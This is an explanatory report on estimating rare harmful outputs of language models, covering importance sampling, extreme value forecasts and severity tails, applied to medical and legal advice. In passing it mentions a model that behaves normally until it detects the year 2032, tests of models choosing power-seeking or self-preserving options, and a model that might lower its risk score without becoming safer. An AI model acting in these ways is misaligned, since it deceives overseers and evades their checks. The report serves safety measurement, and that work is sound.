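The share of failures fell by 89% on the test, from 73% to 8%, but OpenAI estimated that it fell by 65% in challenging mental health conversations in real traffic. OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and cautioned that at such low rates, small changes in measurement can greatly change the figures.

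A developer can use a red team's discoveries to improve an estimate. After the tester finds the methotrexate error, the developer can search the traffic for all questions about methotrexate and put them in a separate group. If there are only a few hundred, specialists can review them all, and each error counts once. If there are too many, they can review a random sample. The developer still has to sample the rest of the traffic for dangers that the red team did not think of.

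## Estimating the chance of a bad answer to one question

Reviewers who audit real traffic usually read one answer to each question. The next person who asks that question may get a different answer, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities.

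Per-question risk, r, is the probability that a model gives a bad answer to one fixed question. If r is 1 in 10, a tester who asks once will get an acceptable answer 90% of the time. If r is 1 in 10,000, the tester will almost certainly see nothing wrong. But if 10,000 people ask the question, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a bad answer.

When "bad" means catastrophic, the overall error rate p is the average of r over all the questions in real use. A p of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one question in 10,000 always gets a catastrophic answer, or that every question gets such an answer once in 10,000 attempts. A developer might fix the first problem by correcting a few facts, but the second would need a different remedy. The developer can't tell which problem it has by reading one answer per question.

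### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk goes undetected when a model is judged on one answer per request. They took 313 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used special wording to get around a model's safeguards. They first collected one answer per request with randomness switched off, so that the model always picked the most likely next token. They then switched randomness on and collected 10,000 answers to each request. They used a model to rate which answers were harmful.

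| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer without randomness | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests that received a harmful answer rose from about five to more than 230. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

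The 74.0% is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful, not the chance that someone who asks once will get a harmful answer. It is also very sensitive to false alarms, because a rater with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time.

Olmo's result suggests that the rater did better than that. If the rater was equally likely to flag any harmless answer, its false-alarm rate can't have been much above 1 in 50,000, or it would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. This is only a rough check, because raters can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, but most of the increase is probably real.

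### Importance sampling

Repeated sampling is impractical as a routine test because, as with p, a precise estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk takes around a million answers, here all to the same question. Importance sampling, an older statistical method, can reduce that number. Researchers draw answers from a second model that gives bad answers more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

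Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the second model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise. The per-question risk is the total probability of all the bad answers:

r = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) doesn't change the total, but it turns the sum into an average over the second model's answers. Researchers can therefore draw n answers from the second model, find the bad ones, and add up their weights:

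estimated r = (1/n) × sum of w(x) over the bad answers, where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

The weights work like the inverse-probability weights in an audit of real traffic. If the second model gives a particular bad answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a bad answer. The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can give every bad answer that the original can.

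Suppose r is 1 in 10,000 and the second model gives a bad answer 20% of the time. In the ideal case, it makes every bad answer more likely by the same factor, so each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A sample of 500 answers from the second model will contain about 100 bad ones, and the estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which equals r.

The only uncertainty is whether the sample happens to contain 90 bad answers or 110. The relative standard error is:

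√((1 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 500)) = 0.089, or about 9%

Direct sampling from the original model would need 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to be as precise. At ten minutes per answer, a physician could read the 500 in about 83 hours but would need about 208,000 hours to read the 1.25 million. In the ideal case, a developer could therefore have experts rate all 500 answers instead of relying on a model rater.

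### Why the measured saving is smaller

Angell and colleagues report that their method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, far short of 2,500 times fewer. The main difficulty is that real weights are uneven.

In an invented example, a patient asks how to take methotrexate, and the original model can go wrong in two ways. One time in 20,000 it recommends a daily dose, and one time in 20,000 it tells the patient to double up after a missed week. The second model recommends a daily dose in 19.96% of its answers and doubling up in 0.04%. Bad answers still total 20%, but a daily-dose answer now has a weight of about 0.00025 and a doubling-up answer a weight of 0.125.

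In 82% of samples of 500 answers, none will recommend doubling up, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. If one such answer appears, it adds 0.00025 to the estimate, raising it to about three times the true risk. Averaged over many samples, the estimate would equal the true risk, but a developer would normally draw only one sample.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

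(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − b)/b + V/b]

Here b is the share of the second model's answers that are bad, and V is the variance of the weights among those bad answers, divided by the square of their mean. In the ideal case V is zero and only the first term remains. In the methotrexate example V is about 124, which raises the relative standard error from 9% to 112%. Direct sampling would then need 16 times as many answers for the same precision, down from 2,500 times in the ideal case.

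A developer can't reliably detect this problem from the sample. In the 82% of samples without a doubling-up answer, all the bad answers have nearly the same weight, so the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can't tell from the observed weights whether the second model undersamples bad answers they haven't seen.

Long answers make the weights more uneven, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the original model than under the second, the weight is about 52. If each is 2% less likely, the weight is about 0.018. Small differences in wording can therefore make the weights of two answers with the same meaning differ by a factor of nearly 3,000.

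To limit the differences, Angell and colleagues blend the second model's token probabilities with the original's, which also ensures that no possible answer has a probability of zero. They also use the second model only for the first part of each answer and the original for the rest, so every token after the switch has a ratio of 1 and leaves the weight unchanged. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the blend and switching point that best matched the original model's own harmful answers.

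The figure of 10 to 20 times also reflects the design of the comparison, which checked estimates from 500 to 1,000 of the second model's answers against reference estimates from 10,000 direct samples. For a request with an r of 1 in 100, even ideal weights would save only a factor of about 25, since direct sampling already works fairly well. For a request with an r of 1 in 10,000, the reference estimate is poor because it would typically rest on one harmful answer, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

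The researchers left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, because there was nothing to compare. The method may also work well on those requests, but this comparison could not test that. Even so, a 20-fold reduction would be useful, because it would cut a physician's reading for one question from 1,667 hours to 83.

A later test was much less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs. The estimate was 31% too low for a disinformation task (true rate 2.6%), 44% too low for a harassment task (3.8%) and 129% too high for a task about illegal goods (0.25%). A single run of direct sampling with the same number of samples would have had relative standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%, so direct sampling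 would probably have done better.

This result may reflect a badly chosen second model more than a flaw in the method. On the disinformation task, the second model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original. Importance sampling can't save anything if the second model is no more likely to err. Liu and colleagues were also testing their own competing method. But the test suggests that a developer can't assume a 10-fold saving without checking.

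### Sycophancy, hallucination and rewording

The tests so far used requests that a model should refuse. Angell and colleagues also tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts), which can occur even when someone asks an innocent question. They used 20 leading questions for each. One was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist.

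A large model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the fault and for coherence, and an answer counted as bad if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It helped most with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

These tests are closer to medical and legal advice, where a fluent but made-up answer can do great harm. But the researchers chose questions likely to prompt made-up answers, because typical questions would have produced too few bad answers to check the estimates against. It is also easier to get a model to invent an octopus's habits than to misstate a safe dose, and the invention is easier to recognise.

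In the same paper, another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings kept the meaning and used no tricks, but they often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is not enough to call a question safe. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk rose from about 1 in 8 million on the original wording to 28% on the worst rewording. For another request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimate rose from zero to 14%.

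Some of this spread comes from the method. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, and 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm a risk of 1 in 8 million. So the researchers also drew 100 answers directly from each model for 100 of the requests. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Qwen did so for 17% and 64%, and Phi-4 for 5% and 31%. The effect of rewording is large, even if the most extreme comparisons overstate it.

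If honest medical questions behave the same way, a precise estimate for one wording could be almost useless. Suppose people ask about a drug in 25 equally common ways, and the model's risk of a bad answer is 28% for one of them and almost zero for the others. The average risk is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from that one wording. As with clustered errors, a tester would learn more from trying many wordings than from repeating one many times.

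A developer can use estimates for many wordings to forecast the highest risk among untested questions, and Angell and colleagues also tried this. But each estimate applies only to the exact wording the researchers tested.

### Rare outputs in very small models

This line of research began with a simpler problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a very small language model rank one particular token as the most likely next one. The models had one to four layers, the stacked processing steps that make up a language model. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

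In the experiments, the model always picks its likeliest token, so only the input is random. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger a given token and then reweights them. Activation extrapolation models the numbers inside the network and calculates how often they would produce that token. Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes research aimed at reducing a model's worst behaviour, including deception. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests before then would reveal the fault, and Hilton argued that examining a model's internals is more promising than looking only at its answers. A rare medical error need not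 involve deception, but it could also become common when the questions change, for example after a new drug with an unusual dosing schedule comes into use.

Importance sampling succeeded in that first comparison, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens it often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. One form of activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing a system for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the estimate that tends to be too high.

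### Searching for extreme answers

A different method comes from physics, where researchers have long needed to simulate events too rare to wait for. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it on a tiny model that writes children's stories. They gave the model one opening about a rhinoceros and asked how often it would continue with text that scores as very hard to read on a standard readability formula.

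Their procedure begins with one continuation, cuts it at a random point and lets the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores. After many repetitions, the continuations follow a tilted distribution:

tilted probability of x ∝ P(x) × e^(−λ × score of x)

The setting λ controls how strongly the rule favours extreme scores, and in which direction. The researchers ran the procedure at many values of λ and combined the results, weighting each continuation to correct for this bias. The original model's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so this version of the method needs only the text of the continuations.

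According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million continuations were enough to study some with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Nobody could confirm that figure by direct sampling. Doubling the length of the runs still substantially changed some estimates for the rarest continuations, though Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with independently known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

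The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to being bad. Readability provides one, but a fatal dose does not, because no simple formula could measure how close an answer that recommends a weekly tablet is to one that recommends a daily tablet. The search also finds whatever earns an extreme score, so many of the continuations scored as hardest to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than difficult prose.

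Liu and colleagues also work without a second model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals so that the unfinished answers can be grouped by how likely each seems to end badly. The method then copies answers in the small groups that look dangerous, drops some from the large, ordinary groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

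For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers start to look dangerous. The method might replace those 10 with 500 copies, each with a fiftieth of the original weight, and keep 500 of the other 990, each with about twice its original weight. Half of the remaining computation then goes to answers that represent 1% of the probability. Because every word comes from the original model, the estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but bad grouping makes it less precise.

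On the three tasks above, this method reduced the errors to 14%, 16% and 26%. On a rarer event in a tiny story model, with a frequency of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a bad answer and reused their old samples, the error of one version of their method stayed below 4%, while the error of Angell and colleagues' method grew from 3% to 58%. A developer who first counted only overdoses and later added missing warnings could run into the same problem.

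### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a second, less safe model, but they blend its token scores with the original model's to create a series of intermediate models. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the less safe model to 1 for the original. They measure how often the intermediate models comply with a harmful request at settings where compliance is common enough to count, then extend the trend to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

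A tester can extend the trend to the original model without seeing that model fail, provided the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a roughly straight line as α increases. The observed rates followed this pattern below 50%. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6. It has fallen tenfold over a step of 0.2, so the trend predicts 0.1% at α = 0.8 and 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, for the original model at α = 1.

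Small errors in the measurements grow quickly when the line is extended to the original model. If the tester drew 100 answers at α = 0.6 and happened to get two bad ones instead of one, the same calculation would predict 0.08%, eight times too high. Pernice and Aranguri fit the line to more than two points, which helps, but not if the trend bends between the last measured point and the original model. They say that the straight line is only an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere.

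Their headline result, a saving of up to 30 times, comes from a test of sorting requests, so it also doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated rate. They took requests that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, had not complied with in 100 attempts, and tested how well each method could separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling here drew directly from the less safe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

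Sorting questions by how likely they are to get a bad answer may be what a developer needs. If there are 1,000 dangerous drug questions and only enough physicians to study 50 of them closely, knowing which 50 are most likely to get bad answers is more useful than having a precise rate for each. Sorting alone would not be enough to estimate p.

### From harmful requests to honest questions

For a patient's question about methotrexate, the hardest requirement to meet is that the second model fail in the same ways as the original. A model that complies with more harmful requests may be just as accurate about drugs. If it recommends a daily dose exactly as often as the original, the weights are close to 1 and sampling from it is no more efficient. A smaller or older model might make more dosing errors, but they could be different ones, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, while the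 original's characteristic error hardly ever appears. The developer would then get a low and stable estimate because the samples missed that error.

Yang and colleagues used a well-matched second model to estimate the chance that a particular token would appear in a short text, at rates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion. On average, this took less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling requires, including the computing used to train the second model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of the estimates for these events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is imprecise, but it would still distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 100,000.

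The researchers could check such rare events because a token's probability is easy to calculate at each step, but there is no similar calculation for whether an answer could kill someone. Their models were also small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers had a good signal to guide training towards each token.

Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of every answer under both models. A chatbot's developer has these probabilities, but an outside tester who sees only the finished text usually does not. Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the weight must include the probability of that reasoning as well as of the answer. Over 5,000 tokens, a 0.1% difference per token, always in the same direction, would multiply the weight by about 150.

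In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only a model's replies, not its probabilities, and tested it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method varies the prompt instead of the answer, so it does not estimate the risk of a bad answer to one question. On those two models, they measured only overlong output. They note that the probabilities they estimated depend on an artificial set of prompts and do not describe real use.

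The rater's mistakes affect all of these methods, and importance sampling can amplify them. In the ideal example with 500 answers, the 400 or so harmless ones have an average weight of 1.25, compared with 0.0005 for the bad ones. Wrongly flagging a single typical harmless answer adds 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. A rater with a specificity of 99% would make about four such mistakes. Missing bad answers does less damage. A sensitivity of 80% lowers the estimate by about 20%, unless the missed answers have large weights.

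Physicians could check every flagged answer among 500 in a few days, so false alarms are easier to handle here than in an audit of a million answers. To find the errors the rater missed, they would also have to read the unflagged answers, which is still feasible for a few dozen questions.

None of these studies has estimated the risk that a model answers an honest question with advice that would lead to a lethal dose or a missed court deadline. Most used small open models. Several measured simple properties of the text, such as whether a particular token appeared or how hard the text was to read. Three relied largely on requests for harmful help, where the main risk is that the model fails to refuse, whereas the risk in medical and legal advice is that it tries to help and gets something wrong. Angell and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating the risk on ordinary questions and extending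 the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

A developer could test the method on honest questions without waiting for a very rare error. The developer would choose a few dozen drug questions on which the model errs about once in 1,000 answers, and draw 100,000 direct samples for each as a reference. Physicians would check the flagged answers and a random share of the others. If 500 weighted samples gave similar rates, the developer would have some reason to trust the method on rarer errors of the same kind.

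## Extrapolating from near misses to deployment scale

A developer who has measured the per-question risk, r, for 1,000 questions can identify near misses as well as bad answers. A question with an r of 1 in 500 is a near miss, though it will probably get a good answer if asked once. If a small test contains several near misses, a much larger set of questions probably contains some with even higher risks. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to forecast how high those risks will be.

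### Extreme value theory

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers planning flood defences use it to estimate, from a century of river levels, the level that a river would exceed only once in a thousand years. They can estimate this without ever having observed such a flood because they can measure how quickly floods become rarer as their height increases.

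This works because the largest values follow regular patterns, as averages do. The average of many measurements tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements are distributed. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three known shapes. Which one depends on whether the values have a fixed upper limit, have a heavy tail in which enormous values keep turning up, or thin out roughly exponentially.

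The last case leads to the Gumbel distribution. Each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, the share of values above it falls by about the same factor. On a chart of the logarithm of that share, the tail is a straight line, which is easy to extend. Anthropic compares extending it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold the water is further down.

Jones and colleagues assume that per-question risks have a Gumbel tail when measured on a suitable scale. They argue for this partly by analogy with the regular way a language model's prediction error falls as training increases. Drawing more questions is a little like searching harder for a bad one. This is a good reason to try the method, but it does not prove that the risks in any particular set of questions will have such a tail.

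### From ten near misses to a forecast

The first step is to turn each risk into a score:

score = −ln(−ln r)

A risk of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93, and 1 in 2 has 0.37. Any score the forecast produces, however high, converts back to a risk below 100%.

The developer then takes the ten highest scores and works out how rare each one is. With 1,000 test questions, about 1 question in 1,000 should reach the highest score and about 10 in 1,000 the tenth highest. Ordinary least squares gives the line that best fits these ten points:

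ln(share of questions above the score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one question in n exceeds, the developer sets the share to 1/n and solves for the score:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

The original paper misprints the sign of b in this formula. The last step converts the score back to a risk with r = e^(−e^(−score)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions about medicines. The riskiest has an r of 1 in 1,000, the tenth riskiest has an r of 1 in 10,000, and the eight ranked between them fall on the line joining them. The fit gives a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For a million questions, ln n is 13.82, so the forecast score is −(13.82 − 22.38)/(−8.00) = −1.07, which corresponds to a risk of about 5.4%.

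| Questions drawn | Forecast of the highest score | Forecast of the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 1 in 18 |

If the developer had asked each of the ten riskiest questions only once, it would have had a 99.7% chance of seeing no bad answers. The forecast is based on the size of the risks, not on failures in the test.

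With only ten points, a single question can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest question had an r of 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for a million questions would rise from 5% to 23%.

Errors in measuring r can do similar damage. Suppose all 1,000 questions have the same true risk of 1 in 1,000, and the developer asks each one 100 times. By chance, about five questions will produce two or more bad answers and about 90 will produce one. The ten highest estimates will be 1% or 2%, which is 10 to 20 times the true risk. A developer therefore needs precise estimates of r for at least the riskiest questions. One way to get them is importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues used. To save effort, Jones and colleagues suggest that developers stop sampling a question once it is clearly not among the riskiest.

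### Which forecast matters for advice

The line can produce forecasts of three different quantities. Worst-question risk is the highest r among n questions, as in the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of questions with an r above some threshold. In the example, about 1 question in 26,000 has an r above 1%. Aggregate risk is the probability of getting at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n questions once:

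aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Worst-question risk matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail, because they need only one question that works. It also matters when very many people send the same question. Developers can use behaviour frequency to find out how many questions cause failures often enough to reproduce and fix.

For advice given to millions of people, aggregate risk comes closest to what the developer needs, but it soon gets too close to 100% to be informative. If the line in the example described all questions, not only the riskiest, the aggregate risk would be 54% for 100,000 questions and over 99.9% for a million. A system that answers 40 million health questions a day would be almost certain to give a bad answer every day, and its aggregate risk would be nearly the same whether it gave ten bad answers a day or ten thousand.

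The expected number of bad answers, n times the average r, is more useful. In the example the average r is about 1 in 130,000, so a million questions would get about eight bad answers and 40 million about 300. Fewer than a tenth of those would come from questions with an r above 1%, and about half from questions with an r below 1 in 2,000. A developer who fixed the answers to every question with an r above 1% would therefore prevent only a small part of the harm. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single question has a high risk.

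### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. A model wrote 100,000 requests about each subject. In most tests, "bad" meant that the model under test wrote one particular sentence containing the information, because the exact probability of a fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate. Their forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, made from samples of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

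The fuller comparison used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. These misses are less serious than their size suggests, because the probability of one exact sentence can be extremely small, and a large relative error in such a number has no practical importance.

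The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln r has a log-normal distribution. It underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Using only the top ten scores therefore seems to be an improvement, because the typical question contains little information about the worst one. The difference was much larger for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average and the log-normal forecasts by a factor of 2,000 or more. For aggregate risk, the factors were about 20 for the Gumbel forecasts and 300 for the log-normal ones.

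A smaller experiment came much closer to rating real answers than the exact-sentence test did. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a telltale word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time. An answer containing the telltale word was not necessarily useful to the person asking.

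They also tried a setting without hostile users, writing about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might give a medical or sales assistant. They then forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a two-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test instructions had pushed the risk above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

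Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the highest risk among untested questions, but their untested set was only about twice the size of the tested one and contained rewordings of the same requests.

None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test questions to one day of ChatGPT's health questions spans 4.6 orders of magnitude, and going to a year's worth spans more than seven. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of questions would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. This is optimistic, because when they used the method to allocate effort between two red-teaming models, its overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further. The forecasts in that test still picked the better model 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100, so the method can be useful for comparisons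 even if its absolute numbers are wrong.

### Why forecasts tend to run high

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies the rarity assigned to the highest scores as one source of the forecast errors. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test questions as a 1 in 1,000 case, but about 63% of the time a question that risky is rarer than that. On average, the extrapolation line therefore makes high risks look more common than they are, and the forecast is too high.

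For a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating. But the size of the overestimate depends on the number of points in the fit, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail, so a developer can't treat it as a fixed safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum describe other ways to assign the rarities that remove this bias on average, though the random error remains.

The tail may also curve. The forecast is too high if risks rise more slowly than the line as questions get rarer, and too low if they rise faster. A developer can't always see the curve in ten points, and adding more brings in ordinary questions that may follow a different pattern.

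### When a dangerous kind of question is missing

The most dangerous error occurs when the test set omits a rare, high-risk kind of question. Suppose 1 in 20,000 questions comes from someone who takes methotrexate and wants an antibiotic for a bladder infection, and the model answers 40% of these questions by suggesting trimethoprim, which is dangerous to combine with methotrexate.

A test of 1,000 questions has a 95% chance of containing none about this interaction. The ten highest scores then come from other topics, and the forecast in the example is still a 5% risk for the worst of a million questions and about eight bad answers in total. But a million questions would include about 50 on this interaction, each with a 40% risk, which would add about 20 bad answers. The true risk for the worst question would be eight times the forecast, and the true number of bad answers would be more than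 three times the forecast.

Fitting the ten points more carefully would not help, because the other questions contain no information about this interaction. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the developer would need about 60,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including one that involves it. Red teaming could find the problem much faster, but only if someone thought of this interaction.

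Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. They measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times larger.

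These results show that the regular pattern in Jones and colleagues' artificial requests may not hold for what people really type. Those requests came from a single set of instructions for each subject, which probably made them more alike than real questions are. The results do not show that a forecast for medical advice would also be too low, because offensive opening words differ greatly from drug interactions and the prompts were unusually provocative.

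The direction of the error is also hard to predict. An earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper applied the forecast to five measures of WildChat conversations, including reply length and a toxicity score. On average, the forecasts were too high for four measures and too low for the fifth. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some measures have a ceiling, so scores level off near it while the forecast keeps rising. Forecasts for the offensive-word measure were too high in this version but too low in the later tests. A correction that works for one measure or set of prompts could therefore make another forecast worse.

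### Training models to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They forecast the large set's highest risks from the small set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

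A model's failures could become easier to forecast because the model has become more dangerous. In one early run, the forecast improved while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise an input's risk of failure.

The researchers tested the method on a small language model that had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Three of the 935 prompts for each password were optimised attacks, and a test set of 44 prompts would miss all three about 87% of the time. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. But in a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without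 stepping on traps, ordinary training improved the forecast about as much as the new method did.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left the replies normal. It reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

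This idea is promising for a developer who must make many forecasts from small tests. For medical advice, its main weakness is that the training data must already contain the rare dangers. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, so there is no evidence that the method would help with a drug interaction missing from the training set. Training also requires a risk score for every input in sets as large as the deployment it imitates. For advice, those scores would depend on whether raters could recognise a lethal answer.

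A model may also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies; the original model had leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. A developer would need a similar independent check for medical answers.

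### The tail of severity

Even a perfect forecast of r would leave out how much harm each bad answer does. That harm has no obvious upper limit, unlike per-question risk, which can't exceed 100%. Most people who follow bad advice may suffer nothing worse than a day of nausea, while a nurse who copies a wrong dose into a hospital's instructions could harm dozens of patients. The questions with the highest r are not necessarily the ones where a bad answer does the most harm, so the tails of risk and harm need separate estimates.

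The Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth, is a simple model of a heavy tail. If the smallest harm counts as 1, the share of harmful cases with a severity above s is:

P(severity > s) = 1 / s^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The average severity is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. The table gives the severity that one in 1,000 harmful cases exceeds, and the share of the average that comes from cases worse than that.

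| α | True average severity | Severity that 1 case in 1,000 exceeds | Share of the average from worse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 100 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 534 | 53% |

If α is 3, a thousand past cases give a good estimate of the average harm. If α is 1.1, more than half of the average harm comes from the worst one in a thousand cases, and a sample of a thousand will often include no case that severe. Most estimates would therefore be too low, and an occasional one would be far too high. Halving the typical error would take about 2,000 times as many cases.

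If α is exactly 1, there is no finite average to estimate. The average of past cases would keep rising as the data grew, from roughly 7 after a thousand cases to roughly 14 after a million. A developer looking only at the first thousand would see no sign of a problem.

Past cases may not be enough to tell whether average severity is finite. With 100 harmful cases and a true α of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval for α would typically run from about 0.9 to 1.3. Average severity would be about 4 at the upper end and infinite at the lower end. This calculation also assumes that severity follows a Pareto distribution exactly, which nobody has shown for AI advice.

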